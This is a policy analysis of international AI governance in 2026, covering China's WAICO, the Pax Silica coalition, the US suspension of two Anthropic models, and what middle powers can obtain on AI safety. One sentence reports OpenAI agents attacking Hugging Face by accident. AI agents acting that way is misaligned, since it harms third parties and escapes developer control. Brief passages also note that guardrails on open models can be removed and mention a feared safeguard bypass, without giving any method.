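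WAICO could become powerful through standards, even without binding rules. If most members adopted the same Chinese tests and technical specifications, companies that wanted to sell to them would have to comply. In Drezner's terms, this would be an attempt to recruit followers for a rival standard. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will shape the standards or simply adopt China's.

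### What the Shanghai statement asks of companies and governments

The July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference was both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting. It drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations and more than 400,000 visitors, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). China, as host, issued a 15-point Chair's Statement, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces in full. Such a statement gives the host's view of a meeting, and attending did not commit any country to it.

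Four of the points deal mainly with security, and they are more specific than the declaration that China and the United States both signed in New Delhi. The statement warns that the most advanced AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It urges the world's leading AI companies to act prudently, put guardrails on language models and deploy advanced models safely. It says AI agents should have defined authority and limits on their behaviour, and that people should be able to trace what the agents do. It also calls for global crisis management and emergency response arrangements to deal with terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

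These are sensible requests, but the statement doesn't say how dangerous a model would have to be before a company must stop, or who would test it. Here it is less demanding than the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024, which China did not sign. The duty of prudence also falls on companies. The Chinese government could impose it on Chinese developers by law, but the statement says only in general terms that countries should promote laws, monitoring and emergency response.

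The statement uses stronger language about access and development. It calls for "urgent actions" on the uneven distribution of resources and power, a phrase it doesn't use about dangerous models. It calls on countries to share research, support open-source communities, recognise one another's standards and consider trade rules for AI. It also calls for fair competition among companies from every country and for stable supply chains.

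The passage on supply chains looks like a criticism of American chip controls. InfoCom reports that at the conference, Xi also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. The same principles would apply to China's rare earth controls, which the statement doesn't mention.

Xi also promised practical help. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, lists 5,000 training places for developing countries, regional centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, and early-warning systems for thirty countries. The warning systems are probably for storms and other natural disasters, since China's weather service presented such a system at the 2025 conference. None of the pledges requires developing countries to limit AI or make any other safety commitment in return.

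### Giving models away

Chinese companies had been publishing model weights for years before WAICO existed, but these releases and the organization now support each other. The 2025 proposal for WAICO already included sharing open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in the same week as the signing ceremony. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an open-source path led by China with an American one based on export controls.

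A government that fears dependence has good reason to like this offer. Once a ministry has copied a model onto its own machines, nobody can suspend it the way Anthropic suspended two of its models after the American order of June 2026. The ministry can also adapt the model to local languages and keep its citizens' data in the country.

The independence is incomplete, though, because the ministry still needs chips, and its copy of the model will soon be out of date. It depends on the Chinese developer to publish the next version, which may not happen. Alibaba has already kept one of its best models closed. The Chair's Statement supports open source but also calls on governments to "respect the independent choices of enterprises", so Chinese companies remain free to abandon the policy China is promoting.

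Those companies also have commercial reasons to publish. A free model attracts developers who may later pay for cloud services or support, and it lets a company with few of the best chips reach users it couldn't serve from its own data centres. American companies use the same strategy. The news list beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* includes Kimi K3 and the first open-weight model from Thinking Machines, an American company. Publishing a model is therefore not in itself evidence of balancing. Better evidence would be Beijing pressing a company to publish a model that the company would have preferred to sell.

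Whatever the motive, open release strengthens the follower's bargaining position by making a race less worth winning. But it is hard to reconcile with the safety half of the Chair's Statement. Anyone, including terrorists and criminals, can remove a published model's guardrails and run agents on a private copy, where the developer can't trace what they do or send out an alert. The statement calls for open source "in a responsible manner" but doesn't specify when publishing would be irresponsible.

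For now, this conflict is less serious than it sounds, because Chinese models are still weaker at hacking and defenders can use open models too. But the lag is only months, and if it stays that short, Chinese developers will soon have to decide whether to publish models with abilities that American companies restrict.

Z.ai will face this decision under the promise about risk thresholds that it made in Seoul in 2024. It can't withdraw a published model if a danger turns up later, so to keep the promise it would have to test much more thoroughly before release than a company with a closed model, or delay publication until defenders had time to prepare.

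### What would separate balancing from the other explanations

| Explanation | What it would lead China to do | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Accept losses to escape American control; reward states that join its side | Few orders for the H200 | Xi offered training to developing countries in general; WAICO is open to every state, including the United States |
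| Commercial expansion | Use WAICO and open models to find customers | WAICO matches suppliers with buyers; companies may fund it | Competitors can use the published models without paying |
| Status | Host the organisation and avoid burdensome rules | The seat in Shanghai; the claim to be the first intergovernmental AI organisation | Prestige doesn't explain why China would turn down useful chips |
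| Development aid | Help poor countries whatever their politics | 5,000 training places; regional centres | The matching platform suggests that China also expects business |
| Concern about safety | Accept limits on its own developers | Specific warnings about AI agents and infrastructure | No threshold, required test or inspection |

The evidence for balancing is strongest for chips, where China seems to be making real sacrifices. It is much weaker for WAICO. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under American sanctions and clearly want American power offset. But Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei also joined, and all three dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. Under Walt's theory, states would be unlikely to seek protection from the United States by joining a neighbour they have reason to fear. These three more likely hope for training, technology or a say in the rules. Since membership demands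 little and is easy to leave, their joining doesn't show how far they would follow China.

China also has mixed motives, and the one it gives publicly is development. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi said WAICO answers the call of the Global South, and that Guterres told the conference every nation "needs a seat at the table". The development explanation is credible as far as it goes, because many members lack skilled people and computing power. But the same programme can serve aid, exports and prestige, and a donor that trains foreign officials on its own systems may win both customers and political support.

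China's motives would be easier to tell apart if they conflicted. Offering its best models or cheaper chips only to countries that stay out of American-led groups would be a strong sign of balancing, because China would lose other customers. If it mainly wanted sales, it would sell to both sides and continue aid to countries that vote against it at the UN. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models once they had caught up with the Americans, that would suggest openness had been a strategy for when they or their country were behind.

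A decline in American pressure would also test whether China is balancing, since a balancing state should then relax. Washington loosened one control when it licensed the H200, and China kept replacing American chips. China may have wanted its own industry in any case. But Washington had promised only a temporary suspension of another rule and tightened its controls again in November 2026, so Beijing had little reason to believe the pressure had really declined.

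To show real concern about safety, China would have to restrict a model that its developers wanted to release. WAICO hasn't yet required any member to do anything like this. None of the clauses Magliveras describes obliges a state to test models, report accidents, admit inspectors or limit what its companies build. The duties he mentions concern money and notice of withdrawal. A state that joins WAICO therefore takes on no known new safety duty, and the ban on military work stops the organisation from addressing some of the gravest dangers.

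The Council might adopt stricter rules later. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding principles without a new treaty, though it isn't clear whether the agreement lets a majority bind members who object. A rule requiring tests before advanced models are released would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies, because the other members have few models to test. China would then be limiting itself within an organisation it founded, which would be much better evidence of concern about safety than any statement it has made in Shanghai.

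## Why states join the leader or keep ties with both sides

Kazakhstan became one of the 29 founders of China's AI organisation in July 2026, three weeks after its AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. In October it was still the only state in both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a defence institute in London. Kazakhstan wants AI to make it less dependent on oil, but it can't produce the technology itself.

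### What the leader offers and what it wants

The United States supplies much of what Kazakhstan needs for AI, and China supplies other parts. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the two main Kazakh-language models are adapted from models that Meta published. Google has agreed to run part of its cloud network from Astana. The American company Firebird plans data centres in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The AI minister says they will hold 100,000 chips and cost $10 billion.

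In Schweller's theory of bandwagoning for profit, states that join the leader should get something that outsiders don't. The evidence from Kazakhstan is mixed. In 2024, a year before Pax Silica existed, the country was already waiting for an American export licence for its first supercomputer, and the machine was running before Kazakhstan joined the group. But the much larger Firebird agreements came in the month it signed. Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, citing Reuters, reports that members can also take part in shared investment opportunities.

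Washington also wants to sell complete AI systems abroad. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Asia-Pacific ministers that American AI was "open for business" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). He was promoting the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had ordered the month before. The Commerce Department invited proposals on 1 April 2026, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Groups of companies had until the end of June to offer a full package of chips, data systems, models and applications. At the New Delhi summit, American officials presented such exports as a way for allies to gain "sovereign" AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The buyer would control how it used the system but would still depend on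 American companies for new chips.

In return, the United States wants minerals, help in protecting sensitive technology, light regulation and, increasingly, loyalty. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 partner governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways".

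A hedging state should refuse such a demand. But Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send the letter, so Kazakhstan may not have had to choose yet. It hasn't visibly suffered for its double membership either, and on 2 October its national telecoms company signed another initial agreement with Firebird.

Other members may have joined because they fear China. The seven founders of Pax Silica are all American allies or close security partners, and Japan, South Korea and Australia have their own reasons to worry about Chinese power. For them, siding with the United States fits Walt's balance of threat better than bandwagoning. Joining may also be profitable, and no one can tell from a signature which motive mattered more.

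### Supply, security and safety in Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). India joined in February 2026. The European Commission signed for the European Union on 25 June, though France had at first opposed joining. The Commission promised "new opportunities for European business" in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, an American technology think tank.

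The full texts are short. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) includes the original declaration, and its *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* contains the statement signed by 35 governments in June. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the San Francisco Declaration, which ten Pax Silica members signed on 15 November.

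| Arrangement | Participants | Main undertakings | Closest it comes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains, investment security and the protection of technology | Recognises that "trustworthy systems" are essential |
| American AI Exports Program, call of April 2026 | Groups of companies | Offer a complete AI package for export | The package must include security and cybersecurity measures |
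| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 governments | Support regulation that promotes innovation and investment | Refers to "secure and trusted" AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 governments | Treat the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure as a shared task | Proposes a working group on "SI security and resilience" |

None of these arrangements requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an accident or delay a release. Their security requirements are mostly about keeping chips, designs and data away from hostile states. This helps safety somewhat, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not stolen, and the same accident could happen in a perfectly guarded data centre.

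The San Francisco text leaves a little more room to address dangerous models, because its signatories define sensitive technologies partly by the risks of "misuse". The proposed working group could therefore take up such models if its members wanted to. The text also proposes a group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", which could discourage that work.

The June statement is harder to reconcile with strict safety rules. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarises it as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". This overstates the text, in which governments only "support" helpful policies and "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment. An earlier agreement with India seems to have been firmer. In Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation*,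 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg describes both countries as pledging to adopt pro-growth rules and let companies "scale rapidly". The version for 35 governments omits the word "rapidly".

A signatory could therefore pass a demanding safety law without clearly breaking its word, though Washington could cite the text in a complaint. American officials haven't ruled out all cooperation on AI risks. A senior State Department official said they were still talking to allies about particular harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). So far the leader has made supply and security a condition of partnership and kept talks on safety optional.

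### When Washington switched off two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone.

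The US government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Other Anthropic models stayed available. The government had lifted the controls by early September, so the suspension lasted less than three months.

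The order was in a sense a safety measure, since a model that helps people break into software is dangerous. But it restricted access by nationality rather than by risk. A British hospital's security team lost access because it was foreign, while an American criminal would have kept it if Anthropic had been able to distinguish American users from foreign ones. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration as shaping the industry case by case without clear rules, which makes such decisions hard for an ally to predict.

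The order did not visibly drive allies away from the United States. The leaders of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, met in Évian, France, three days later and had lunch with executives from Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. On 25 June the EU joined Pax Silica, and MLex counted ten new signatories that week. Brookings reports rapidly growing suspicion of American reliability, but it notes that governments still turned to Washington's framework because they had no alternative of their own.

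Their spending plans didn't change much either. South Korea had already begun a programme to develop its own models, and nine days before the order the Commission had proposed new criteria for buying cloud and AI services. In February 2025 the EU hoped to raise €20 billion for very large AI data centres, known as gigafactories. When it opened the tender on 30 July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion in public money and hoped private investors would add at least €20 billion. The suspension may have strengthened the case for independence, but it didn't lead the EU to increase the public contribution.

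### Four strategies for dependent states

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for states that can't avoid relying on American or Chinese technology. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

The Netherlands specialises in lithography machines, which ASML makes. Kazakhstan hedges by keeping ties with both sides. Germany shares sovereignty by putting money and regulatory power into EU programmes, though member states still compete to host the data centres.

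The United Arab Emirates comes closest to alignment with the United States, which can require giving up Chinese technology. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the country's leading AI company, after G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft said the two companies had also given the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about secure and responsible AI. Abu Dhabi has since become the site of a large data centre in the American-led Stargate project. The Emirates have signed Pax Silica and the San Francisco text, and have not joined China's organisation.

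Few states follow only one strategy. South Korea specialises in memory chips and helped found Pax Silica, but more than half of its chip exports in 2024 went to China. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that states in this position can do more than protect themselves.

### Could South Korea, Singapore or India broker a safety deal?

Tran, of the London School of Economics, points out that nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers. Methods for explaining an answer often produce a plausible story afterwards, and different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same answer. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models secret, and governments have military ones. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and risk reports. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on trials without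 always knowing exactly how the drugs work.

The United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, which gives power to whoever runs trusted procedures. Tran thinks technically able states with ties to both can mediate and certify. She calls them technological swing states and describes a different method for each of her three cases.

South Korea delays and hedges. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects and offers tools that companies elsewhere can adopt, such as its 2019 framework for governing AI. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards development, and Tran finds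 similar language in later talks.

These cases are good evidence that middle powers can win exemptions and influence wording, but much weaker evidence that they can help rivals trust each other. South Korea's waivers protected its own factories, and Washington replaced them with yearly permission at the end of 2025. Tran also credits South Korea's diplomacy for its place in the top group of trusted buyers under a January 2025 American chip rule, but the Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before it took effect.

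The theory also has a gap, because not knowing how a model reaches its answers is different from not knowing what a rival state is doing. To verify a cap on training, inspectors need to count chips and see which training runs are using them, which doesn't require understanding the model's answers. A Singaporean inspector would need access to American and Chinese data centres to do this. Neither power has offered access, and Singapore can't compel it. Singapore lacks the leverage of a drug regulator, whose certificate matters because a company can't sell the drug without it.

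A neutral inspector could still solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections reveal too much to an enemy. Beijing might prefer Singaporean inspectors to American ones if it believed the Singaporeans would report only whether China was complying. Such an inspector would need both sides' confidence, but all three of Tran's states have since moved towards one side. South Korea and Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and India joined two months later. In November all three signed the San Francisco text, which uses the terms "aligned partners" and "hostile actors".

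India made an earlier offer of this kind in the mid-1980s, when it joined Argentina, Greece, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania in proposing to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The offer was of little use unless both governments wanted a halt. Moscow welcomed the idea, but Washington didn't want to stop testing and turned it down.

None of the three is known to have brokered a safety commitment between the United States and China. The promises those two governments have made to each other since 2024 came from direct talks. South Korea came closest when it and Britain co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, where American and Chinese companies promised to set risk thresholds. That was an achievement, but the promises did not bind any government. In 2025, Singapore brought researchers from both countries together to agree on priorities for safety research, but this did not commit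 any government either.

MeriTalk reports that India got both the United States and China to sign the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, alongside Russia and Iran. India joined Pax Silica the same week, so a state can side with the United States on supply chains and still host a declaration that China will sign. The declaration asked for very little on safety, though. A broker may have helped somewhere through quiet mediation that left no public trace, but no known result can be credited to it.

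### What Brussels, London and The Hague can obtain

Middle powers have had more success regulating companies than winning promises from governments. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Act's timetable allows the Commission to impose them from August 2026.

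These duties are more demanding than anything the United States has promised another state, and most large American developers signed the EU's code of practice for meeting them. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are good evidence that access to its market gives the EU leverage over companies, though they had already been doing some of the required testing.

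But the threshold is a poor measure of danger. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 was trained with about 35 times the threshold amount of compute, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which scores higher, used less than half of it. The Commission can designate a smaller model as risky, but until it does, the rule burdens American companies more than Chinese companies with equally capable models. The US government already dislikes the law, and this disparity gives it a fair reason to complain.

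The Act's enforcement also has weak points. Tran notes that officials may demand confidential information only when it is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act doesn't define, so companies can use trade secrecy to delay them. A developer can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did with some versions of Llama in 2024. Europeans would then lose access to the model, but the developer could keep building it. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that regulate American technology companies. The EU therefore has the most leverage over duties that would cost developers less than losing European customers, which may include testing but almost certainly not a ceiling on capability.

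Britain relies on its expertise to gain access to American models. Its AI Security Institute examines them before release because developers find the work useful. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards and that the company had fixed some of them, a concrete change of a kind that most diplomatic declarations have not produced.

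But no British law obliges an American developer to let the institute test its models or to follow its advice. Washington could also interrupt the arrangement. Taken literally, the June order to Anthropic covered British government testers and all other non-Americans. Britain has influence as long as both the company and the American government want its help. That influence is probably enough to get a flaw repaired but not to stop a release.

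The Netherlands has the strongest physical leverage, but has used it mainly for American purposes. After American lobbying, the Dutch government kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China from 2019 and restricted some older ones in 2023. To use this leverage against the United States, it would have to threaten TSMC and other chipmakers that supply American companies. That would hurt ASML, and the United States could retaliate by withholding the American parts used in ASML's machines.

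The Netherlands might do more for safety by sharing what it knows about ASML's chipmaking machines than by imposing an embargo. China's chip factories still use many older ASML machines, and records of where they are and how much they can produce would help inspectors estimate how many AI chips China makes. Japan and South Korea could add what their own suppliers know. These governments could offer this information for use in an agreement between Washington and Beijing in exchange for a say in its rules, but they would have to ask for that say before handing over the records.

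### A coalition beside the American budget

Brookings accepts that Europe, Japan and South Korea can't match the superpowers. It proposes that they share large training runs, testing and data, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. In these fields, buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price or performance.

Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. If the gigafactory tender raises the full €30 billion hoped for (about $35 billion), that would be a twentieth of what five American companies may invest in 2026. Noetra, Japan's industrial AI project, has 44 investors and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, roughly a quarter of the number Firebird plans for Kazakhstan. Noetra still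 has to buy those chips from an American supplier.

EU governments have more power as customers than as investors. Their public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If the coalition needed $300 billion over five years, the annual $60 billion would be less than 3 percent of this spending. This comparison makes the plan look easier than it is, because most of the money pays for things like roads and hospital care, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

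Members of a purely allied project would have to hold together under pressure. Brookings expects that Washington might threaten chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage them. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American troops, would find a threat to security ties harder to ignore than France would. The draft letter's ban on "duplicative initiatives" is also broad enough to cover such a project. Delay is another danger, since Europe's first gigafactories won't open until about mid-2028 and Noetra's main robotics model is due around 2030.

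However, the coalition could promote safety without outspending its rivals. Brookings designed it to preserve independence and doesn't propose safety duties, but its members could agree to buy AI only from suppliers, including Chinese ones, that pass common tests and report serious incidents. That would extend the EU's method to Japanese and South Korean customers, so a developer that stayed away would lose more sales.

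The same coalition could also add to the danger if it became a third bloc trying to build the most capable models, because each additional team makes disaster more likely in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Brookings advises against building such models anyway, because members can adapt open-weight models cheaply. This advice depends partly on Beijing, which has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models, according to Outlook Business. If China stopped publishing them, middle powers would have a stronger reason to build their own and less bargaining power with Washington.
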